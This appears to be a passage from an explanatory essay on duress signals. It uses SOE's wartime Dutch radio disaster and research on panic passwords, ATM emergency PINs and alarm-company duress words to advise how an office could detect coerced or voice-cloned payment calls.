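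The evidence against Lauwers's radio was stronger. He had sent 17 messages while free, all with the correct check. An operator who forgot the check one time in five would have only about a 2% chance of doing that. London investigated each missing check separately and didn't compare an operator's messages over time, so it missed the difference between an operator like Bégué, who never bothered with the check, and one who had suddenly stopped using it.

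MI6 took the same kind of signal seriously. When the Germans made its agent Wim van der Reyden transmit in early 1942, he omitted his check and MI6 broke contact. MI6 did the same that October, when the Germans tried to use another agent's radio. This may have been easier for MI6 because it wasn't trying to build a force of 1,070 Dutch saboteurs by radio, but van der Reyden's case shows that omitting a check could work if the listener was willing to lose the contact.

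SOE could also identify an operator by their "fist", a personal rhythm on the Morse key, and it began to record fists before agents left England. But about half a dozen German operators imitated the fists well enough to run all the Dutch sets, much as an impostor now uses a voice clone.

### What Leo Marks tested

Leo Marks, SOE's young head of codes, became suspicious because the Dutch agents never made coding mistakes, according to *Blunders behind enemy lines*, The Independent's review of his memoir. Agents elsewhere made them as they worked in cold attics and listened for footsteps. The lack of mistakes undermined Blizard's excuse, since an operator too nervous to remember his check should have made other mistakes as well.

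Marks later described two tests. In one, a British operator signed off with "HH", short for "Heil Hitler", which German operators used routinely. The supposed Dutch agent replied "HH" at once. In the other, Marks sent a message too garbled for an ordinary agent to decode without asking for a repeat. The reply showed that someone had decoded it, which suggested a professional codebreaker at the other end.

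These were good tests because the Germans didn't know they were being tested. But our main source for them is Marks, who described them decades later in an account that makes him look good. He reported his suspicions in January 1943, and his superior told him not to discuss them. Marks was 22, spoke no Dutch and had never worked in the field, so the section's officers could easily dismiss him.

London also kept asking agents to come home and report in person. Giskes couldn't allow that, so he invented a fatal gunfight for one leader, a death in France for the next and arrests in Paris for two other men. If genuine agents were killed or arrested on one recall in five, four such losses in a row would happen by chance once in 625 times. The real probability was higher, because one compromised escape route could cause several losses, but London should have become suspicious well before the fourth.

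### Rivalry and hope

SOE's staff had reasons not to examine their Dutch network too closely, since admitting that it was a German invention would have hurt SOE's standing. MI6 disliked having a competitor, and Lashmar and Staerck report that it tried to use the Dutch disaster to absorb SOE. Van Der Mandele, a Dutch economist who has written about the affair, counts only two other great assets that SOE could point to before March 1943, its secret armies in France and its sabotage of heavy water production in Norway.

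Personal feuds also hindered cooperation. *Loyalty and Secret Intelligence* (Braat, 2018) argues that cooperation among the British and Dutch services in London depended more on personal loyalty than on formal procedures. The first head of SOE's Dutch section refused to work with François van 't Sant, a Dutch intelligence chief, and campaigned against him. Van 't Sant is said to have warned the Dutch queen from June 1942 that things were going suspiciously well, but few listened.

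The section's officers also badly wanted the network to exist. A memo of May 1943 describes a finished sabotage organisation of 62 cells and about 420 men, "ready for action". SOE's post-mortem found that people had raised serious doubts as early as July 1942, and it criticised the section for failing to test them.

### A plot, a traitor or a blunder

Many Dutch people found incompetence on this scale hard to believe. Some argued that Britain had sacrificed the agents to make Germany expect an invasion of the Netherlands. Lauwers always believed something like this, and the burned telegrams and closed archives encouraged the idea.

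The evidence is against the theory that London ignored the signals as a bluff. The Allies chose their invasion site only in 1943, when the German radio game had been running for about a year, and TracesOfWar finds no sign that Germany enlarged its garrison because of it. The RAF lost 12 aircraft and 83 men on flights to the Netherlands, which are heavy losses for a bluff. A different British committee was in charge of deceiving the enemy with double agents. MI6 burned the telegrams from SOE's other countries as well as the Dutch ones. The writer Pieter Hans Hoets, a prominent supporter of the theory, abandoned it after talking to Foot.

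Others suspected a traitor in London. The German interrogators encouraged this by telling each prisoner that headquarters had betrayed him, and they knew so much about SOE's training schools that many prisoners believed them. A Dutch official inquiry left some suspicion of treachery at SOE, according to The Spectator (1953). The usual suspect is Seymour Bingham, who succeeded Blizard. TracesOfWar argues that Bingham can't have been guilty because he hadn't joined the section when the game began. That doesn't rule out his helping the Germans after he joined. But the Germans didn't need a traitor, because their prisoners and captured papers could supply what they knew.

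A blunder is the best explanation for why London ignored the Dutch agents' duress signals, because SOE's French section made the same mistake. After the Germans captured the operator Gilbert Norman in Paris in June 1943, London received a message without his true security check and told him to be more careful. A plot to sacrifice Dutch agents wouldn't explain that error.

### Thirty false alarms and one real one

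A modern group would have the same difficulty with forgetful members. Imagine that the 300 people who deal with Senator Helen's office agree to mention the weather in every sensitive call, and to leave it out if someone is coercing them. They make 3,000 such calls a year and forget the weather in 1% of them. If one call is a real cry for help, the office will hear

2,999 × 0.01 ≈ 30 false alarms

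and one real one. The chance that any given alarm is real is 1 in 31, or about 3%.

Before the alarm, the chance of coercion was 1 in 3,000, so the missing remark has made it about a hundred times as likely. The office should respond with a quick, discreet check. If each check takes ten minutes, 31 of them take just over five hours a year. If the office sent the police each time, somebody would tell the staff to stop after a few embarrassing visits.

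Staff can also lose interest even if false alarms never embarrass them. If the real alarm is equally likely to come at any point among the 31 alarms, there is a 68% chance that the first ten are all false. By the eleventh, the person taking the call may assume that callers sometimes just leave out the weather remark.

Keeping a record for each member helps a great deal. If three people never mention the weather and make ten calls each, they produce all 30 false alarms. An omission by anyone else is then almost certainly a real duress signal. The office should retrain those three or give them another signal, since nobody can tell when they are in trouble.

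### Two escaped agents

Two captured agents, Pieter Dourlein and Ben Ubbink, climbed out of Haaren prison during a thunderstorm on the night of 29 August 1943. Giskes guessed that they would try to warn London, so he used one of the captured radios to report that the Gestapo had arrested both men and turned them into German agents, and that they were on their way to England.

In November they reached Switzerland, where the Dutch military attaché cabled their account to London. The Dutch colonel who worked with SOE believed it, but his British colleague didn't. When the two men arrived in London on 1 February 1944, SOE arrested them. Ubbink contradicted himself on some details, and both had accepted help from a man London wrongly thought was a German agent. They spent several weeks in Brixton prison before the British released them in June, with an apology from the head of SOE.

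It was reasonable for SOE to question the men, because a genuine escaper and a turned agent would tell much the same story. But SOE should have given the radio message very little weight, since a free network would have sent it to expose traitors and the Germans would have sent it to discredit honest men. Like the cloned voice that falsely cancels a code word, the message came over the channel that was in doubt. SOE needed to test the network by some other route, which it could do without deciding whom to believe.

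General warnings can also hurt genuine members. Three more agents escaped from Haaren that November, after London had told the Dutch resistance not to trust SOE's organisation. One of the three, Anton Wegner, got little help as he tried to reach Switzerland, and the Germans recaptured him in Belgium.

### Leaving something out or putting something in

A group can instead choose a spoken duress word, such as Ana's mention of an uncle she doesn't have. The two kinds of signal fail in different ways.

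| | Omitting a usual phrase | Saying a special word |
|---|---|---|
| What the captive must do | Nothing | Say it naturally while the captor listens |
| If a free member forgets | False alarm | Nothing happens |
| If the line is bad | May cause a false alarm | May hide a real one |
| If an impostor doesn't know the scheme | His call raises the alarm | His call sounds normal |

Leaving out an agreed phrase suits a captive who is reading from someone else's script, as Lauwers was. It can also expose a voice clone, because an impostor who has never heard of the weather rule will probably break it. But every member has to remember the phrase on every ordinary call, perhaps for years.

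A special word causes far fewer false alarms. If members of Helen's group said it by accident once in 10,000 calls, the office would hear a false alarm about once every three years. But if only half of coerced members managed to say it, the office would miss half the real cases. For 300 busy people the word is probably the better choice, since most would soon forget about the weather. A few people who handle large payments could use both.

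If his account is right, Lauwers tried both kinds of signal, leaving out his security check and putting the word "caught" into his messages. London had staff looking for the omission, and they reported it to someone who explained it away, but nobody was looking for "caught".

### What to decide before the alarm

In *Re: Leo Marks*, a post to a cryptography mailing list, Reinhold (2001) says the main lesson is that people who use authentication need clear procedures for a failed check. Otherwise they get used to accepting failures.

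Helen's office should first decide who receives the alarm. At SOE, the alarm went to the officer whose network was in question. SOE had a signals security section from 1942, but Foot reports that it had little contact with the sections running agents and spent its time on technical matters. Helen's staff should report an alarm to someone who can stop a payment and doesn't mind if the deal falls through.

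The office also has to decide what to stop immediately. Blizard delayed an agent but let a supply drop go ahead, although the same Germans would collect both. If Helen calls Marcus, the finance manager, and doesn't mention the weather, he should hold the payment she asks for and any other transfer she requested that day. He also shouldn't send anyone to meet her at an address she gives.

SOE's French section made that last mistake in July 1943. It wasn't sure whether Norman was free, so it sent a message to his radio asking for an address. Two of its men in Paris, Nicolas Bodington and Jack Agazarian, thought the address was probably a trap and tossed a coin to decide who should go. Agazarian lost, and the Germans arrested him when he went there. Foot points out that they could have invented an excuse to send somebody else to look.

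Marcus's reply needs planning too. "You forgot the weather" would tell a captor what to ask Helen about. An ordinary answer such as "Fine, the bank may take an hour" gives Marcus time to contact her driver, her husband or whoever else should be with her. He needs to know in advance whom to ring and when to call the police.

Only evidence from outside the suspect call should end the alarm. In May 1944 SOE officer Gerry Morel flew over France to speak by short-range radio telephone to Frank Pickersgill, an agent he suspected the Germans had captured. The Germans had one of their own men answer, but his English wasn't good enough, and Morel knew at once that he wasn't Pickersgill. A voice clone might pass that test today. SOE also sent personal questions, and five captured agents refused to help the Germans answer them, even after their captors had plied them with drink.

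SOE eventually stopped relying on radio to arrange safe landings. When it resumed flights to the Netherlands in March 1944, it had to drop agents "blind", with nobody waiting for them, according to a secret official history in the British file *CAB102 652*. The Germans still caught four of the first six in May, but those four had already delivered their instructions to the resistance.

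## Panic passwords and a coercer who knows the scheme

A criminal who is holding Helen captive doesn't need a voice clone, because he can make her ring Marcus, her finance manager, and ask for $40,000. The voice, the phone and the code word are all genuine. If Marcus calls her back, she will confirm the payment because the man is still standing next to her, so only a duress signal can warn Marcus.

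The signal also has to work against someone who expects it, as the Germans did after London's messages mentioned the security checks. A criminal today can read about duress words online.

### What the coercer can do

Clark and Hengartner, in *Panic Passwords*, analysed this problem for computer systems in 2008. A panic password looks normal to anyone watching, but it secretly tells the system that someone is forcing the user to log in. The analysis involves a victim (Alice), a receiver (Bob, who may be a person or a computer) and a coercer (Oscar). In Helen's case, Marcus is the receiver. Clark and Hengartner trust the receiver and make four assumptions about the coercer:

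1. He knows how the scheme works, though not the passwords themselves.
2. He can watch the victim enter a password, or make her reveal it and enter it himself.
3. He can make her log in several times, with a different password each time.
4. He can make her write down all her passwords and then choose the order himself.

*On the Necessity of Pre-agreed Secrets for Thwarting Last-minute Coercion* (2026), a study of online voting, gives a useful standard for judging any such scheme. The scheme must let the victim evade the coercer's demand almost every time and leave the coercer little chance of telling whether she obeyed.

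### Using both passwords, or picking one at random

The best-known scheme, which Clark and Hengartner call 2P, gives the user one normal password and one panic password. Suppose an employee's code for the office alarm is 4071 and her panic code is 4017. Both switch off the siren, but 4017 also calls the police.

A burglar who forces a victim to open the office wants to avoid any alarm. Making her enter both her real code and her panic code would certainly raise one, so he does better to make her write down both and toss a coin to choose which to use. Even if she lies about which is which, he avoids the alarm half the time. Clark and Hengartner think a 50% risk of arrest would probably still deter most burglars.

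Two passwords work much less well at a cash machine. In one example, the panic PIN makes the machine pay out marked notes and alert the police. The robber expects to be gone before the police arrive and only wants some unmarked money. He makes the victim withdraw cash twice, with a different PIN each time. One of the two withdrawals must be unmarked, and he can work out which one later.

A payment requested by phone can resemble either case. The coercer can make Helen call twice and ask for $20,000 each time, using one word on the first call and the other word on the second. If Marcus judges each call separately, the coercer will get one of the payments. If a duress word cancels everything Helen has requested that day, the second call can cancel the first payment, but only if the money hasn't left yet. This is another reason to hold large transfers for a few hours.

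### A temporary lock, or a rule for making panic passwords

For cash machines, Clark and Hengartner propose locking the account when someone uses two different valid PINs within a set period. The lock lasts longer than the robber can safely stay. It is the same whichever PIN came first, so the robber can't learn from it which one was normal. Locking the account after the panic PIN alone would be a mistake, because he could threaten to hurt the victim if the account locked.

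The lock doesn't prevent the coin toss, so the coercer still succeeds half the time. If he knows that the customer used her normal PIN a few minutes earlier, he can tell that any PIN that triggers the lock is the panic one. A customer who enters the panic PIN by accident and then corrects herself will also lock her own account. A violent partner or an employer can wait for the lock to expire, or trigger it deliberately to keep someone from voting online.

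A victim facing a patient coercer needs a supply of panic passwords that won't run out. The system can treat everything except the real password as a panic password. She then has nothing extra to remember, but every typing mistake raises a silent alarm, and she sees no error message.

Their better version, 5-Dictionary, uses a password of five dictionary words. Any other five dictionary words signal panic, and anything else produces an ordinary error. A dictionary of 25,000 words gives

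25,000⁵ ≈ 2⁷³ possible passwords

so the coercer can't hope to guess the real one. Typing "hrose" for "horse" is harmless, although "house" would raise the alarm. Clark and Hengartner expected the system to catch many typing errors in this way, but they didn't measure how many and called for tests with real users.

They also left one problem largely unsolved. If the normal and panic passwords produce different results that the coercer can see, he can compare them. For example, a server might answer a panic password with fake credit card numbers, but the coercer could log in again with another password and notice that the numbers had changed. On Helen's call, he cares whether the money arrives. If he keeps her until it does, a duress word only gives others more time to find her.

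### Emergency PINs for cash machines

In 2009 Congress told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to study cash machines that could call the police. In the FTC's *Report on Emergency Technology for Use with ATMs* (2010), staff found that no cash machine had ever used an emergency PIN, despite a persistent rumour that entering a PIN backwards summons help. Joseph Zingher had patented a reverse-PIN system in 1998 but never found a bank to buy it. Under his system, customers whose PINs read the same both ways would enter a different number, such as 3333 for 2222 or 3443 for 4334.

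With no machines to study, the staff relied mostly on opinions and rough estimates. They doubted that emergency PINs would prevent much crime. Some research suggested that most robbers wait until the customer has taken out the money. Only about a quarter of police responses to reported robberies took five minutes or less, and a robber could be gone by then. Banks feared that frightened customers would fumble with the second PIN and get hurt because they seemed to be stalling. The staff found no evidence for or against this fear.

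Zingher put the cost at $25 a machine, or about $10 million nationwide, while Illinois officials estimated that physical changes alone would cost $1,500 or more per machine. The staff concluded that the benefits might not exceed the costs, but said the evidence was too weak to settle the question.

Some of these objections matter less on the telephone. Saying "pelican" is easier than reversing a PIN, and if Marcus can hold a payment for two hours, the police don't need to arrive within five minutes. But Helen could still forget the word, or hesitate long enough to make the coercer suspicious.

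*The Password You Hope You Never Use* (2025), a survey of 281 people, found that respondents thought duress passwords would suit critical institutions, where a successful attack could have serious consequences, and personal accounts such as banking. These opinions don't show whether the respondents could use a duress password correctly.

*E-Vote Your Conscience* (Merino, Azhir and colleagues, 2024) reports on a mock election in a Boston park. The 120 participants created a real voting credential and learned about fake ones, which look identical but cast votes that don't count, so a voter can hand one to a coercer. Afterwards, 96% understood the idea and 53% said they would create fakes in a real election, but 10% voted with a fake by mistake, even though nobody was threatening them.

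Mistakes are more likely when the two secrets are similar. The Hamilton Police Service's *alarm tip sheet* (2023), from Canada, warns that people often mix up the digits and send silent alarms by accident when their duress code is their normal code with the last two digits reversed. The codes 4071 and 4017 would have this problem.

### What to say and what to do

Helen can give a spoken duress signal either by saying another word when Marcus asks for her code word or by slipping an agreed phrase into the conversation.

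A phrase needs to suit the call. Kristiana Wrixon, of the Suzy Lamplugh Trust, a British personal safety charity, says "red file" fits into a professional conversation more easily than "jam sandwich". But it would be a poor choice for an office that keeps red files, because staff would say it by accident. A replacement word doesn't have to fit the conversation, but it should seem as plausible a code word as the real one and sound quite different from it.

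Suppose Helen's normal word is "anchor" and her duress word is "pelican". She calls Marcus while the coercer listens and says, "I need forty thousand to go to Northgate Printing today." Marcus asks for her word, as he always does. "Pelican," she says. "Thanks," Marcus replies. "It'll go in the next batch, so allow two hours." He takes down the account number and says goodbye.

| Moment | What Marcus says aloud | What he does silently |
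|---|---|---|
| Helen says "pelican" | "Thanks," just as he would after "anchor" | Notes the time and the details of the request |
| She asks when the money will go | "Allow two hours," as for any large payment | Blocks this payment and everything else she has requested that day |
| The call ends | An ordinary goodbye | Calls the police, then Helen's deputy, from another phone |
| Someone rings to ask about the delay | "It's still being processed" | Tells the police about the call |

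Alarm companies already handle spoken duress words in much the same way. Operators at Surety, a home security company, accept the word as if it were the normal password, finish the call and then send the police, according to *Verbal Duress Question*, a thread on its support forum.

Marcus may need help while Helen is still on the line. Security officer Mark Hardison suggests that a control room can pass on a duress alarm by asking a patrol officer to read an electric meter. Marcus could likewise ask a colleague for "the March printing invoice" if they had already agreed what that meant.

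Marcus also has to ask for the word every time, even when he is certain he is talking to Helen. In *CS not responding appropriately*, a Surety customer complained that an operator had cancelled an alarm without a passcode because the phone number and name matched. The customer pointed out that this left no chance to give a duress word. Helen loses the same chance if Marcus skips the question because he knows her voice.

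Calling Helen back is riskier after a duress word than after an ordinary suspicious call. Northern911's *NEW Standard Alarm Monitoring Procedures July 2025* (2025) tell operators to send the police immediately and then ring the premises, where a coercer might hear the phone. According to *Monitoring response Scenarios*, Surety also sends the police first but then calls the customer's other contacts instead of the premises. That seems safer. But if Marcus always calls back before a large payment, he should call this time too, without believing what Helen tells him, because a coercer who knows the routine would notice if he didn't call.

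### A coercer with both words and a clone

The coercer may refuse to let Helen speak to Marcus. He makes her write down "anchor" and "pelican", tosses a coin to pick one, and calls Marcus in her cloned voice. Helen can no longer choose the word or slip in a phrase about a red file. Clark and Hengartner assumed that a coercer could type in a victim's password himself, and a voice clone lets him do the same with a spoken word.

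He picks "anchor" half the time. If Helen has k duress words as well as her normal one, and he makes her write down all of them, his chance of picking the normal word is

1 / (k + 1)

If Marcus wrongly treats each call separately, the coercer can also keep trying words. After m calls with m different words, the chance that one of them was the normal word is m / (k + 1).

| Duress words (k) | Chance with one call | Chance with two calls, if Marcus ignores the first alarm |
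|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 100% |
| 2 | 33% | 67% |
| 4 | 20% | 40% |
| 9 | 10% | 20% |

Nine duress words would be hard to remember, and members would say one by accident more often. In *Duress Words Question*, Surety staff recommend only one for these reasons, although their system allows several. If callers say each word by accident once in 10,000 calls, using nine instead of one would raise the office's false alarms from about one every three years to nearly three a year.

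A better approach is to keep the number of duress words secret. If Helen has two, she can write down only those and claim that one of them is her normal word. Marcus gets the warning whichever one the coercer picks. If the coercer suspects a trick and demands a third word, she has only her normal word left. *Plausible Deniability in Fully Homomorphic Computation* (2026) describes the same limit for decoys that hide encrypted computations. The user can't make new decoys once coercion has started, so her protection depends on how many she hasn't yet revealed.

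A rule avoids that limit. Helen and Marcus could agree that her normal word is "quince" and that any other fruit means she is in trouble. She can then give the coercer pear, plum, fig and as many others as he wants, and he can't tell whether the real word is on the list. This is a spoken version of 5-Dictionary and has the same weakness, which is that Helen raises a false alarm if she forgets "quince" on an ordinary day and says "pear". For a few people who approve large payments, that is probably acceptable. The rule also catches an impostor who knows the scheme uses fruit but has never met Helen, since almost any guess triggers the alarm.

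None of these methods helps if the coercer already knows the normal word, perhaps because he recorded an earlier call. He can order Helen to say "quince", or say it himself in her cloned voice. He can also use codes on her phone if he can read the screen. If Helen makes the call herself, she can still signal duress by adding an agreed phrase. If a clone makes it, Marcus hears no signal, and he would have to confirm a very large payment with somebody who can see that Helen is safe.

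### One duress word for 300 people, or one each

The simplest arrangement for Helen's 300 contacts is a single duress word that they all know. Cox Business, which sells alarm systems, tells companies to share one duress code with all trusted employees. Members have only one word to recognise, and any of them can use it on a call to any other.

But one compromised holder can make a shared duress word unsafe for everyone, and a word with 300 holders is very likely to leak. An outsider can't use a stolen duress word to get money, but he can listen for it and may hurt a captive who says it. The group probably won't notice the leak, because the thief never has to say the word himself. Someone who only wants to cause trouble could also use the word to send the police to innocent people.

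A shared duress code has already become public in home security. In 2013 an ADT technician told the journalist Brian Krebs that the company's technicians routinely set the same duress code, 2-5-8-0, the middle column of the keypad, on every alarm like his. Krebs on Security (2013) explains that a thief who entered it would silence the siren and also alert the police, but might have time to steal valuables before they arrived. One reader feared that an armed intruder watching him type the code would recognise it.

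Individual duress words limit the damage to one member, but each member then needs an individual normal word too. Suppose all 300 people share the normal word "harbour", and Victor has sold it to a criminal who is now holding Dina. If she says her private duress word instead of "harbour", the criminal knows at once that she has disobeyed him. She could still use a private phrase elsewhere in the call. Surety offers both a universal normal password that every contact can use and separate ones for each contact, according to its support threads *How to Update Monitoring Station Contacts and Passwords* and *Pin vs Password*.

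With two private words each, 300 members need 600 words. That is manageable if they mostly call Helen's office, where a few trained staff can look up the caller's words. It doesn't work if any member may call any other, because each person would have to recognise 299 other people's duress words, and all 300 members would again know every duress word.

The office's list also becomes worth stealing, because a thief who copied it would recognise every member's duress word. The office could keep the list in a program that lets staff type in the word they hear and shows them only "normal" or "duress". *ARMOR* (2026), a design for protecting stored passwords, suggests something similar for logins: a second version of each account's protection would let the user in normally but raise a silent alarm. The paper presents this as a possible extension and doesn't evaluate it.

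For Helen's office, the best compromise is probably to give the dozen people who can approve payments private normal and duress words, and to give everyone else a shared duress phrase.

Members also need a safe way to replace their words. Clark and Hengartner warn that a coercer can exploit any system for resetting panic passwords. He could make Helen tell Marcus that she has forgotten her words and needs a reminder. If Marcus replied that "anchor" was the normal one, the coercer would no longer have to guess. Clark and Hengartner therefore recommend that people create and reset panic passwords for serious uses in a controlled place, away from any coercer. The voting system in the Boston study is designed to use a private booth for this. Helen could choose new words alone with Marcus in his office, and he should refuse to repeat or change them over the phone.
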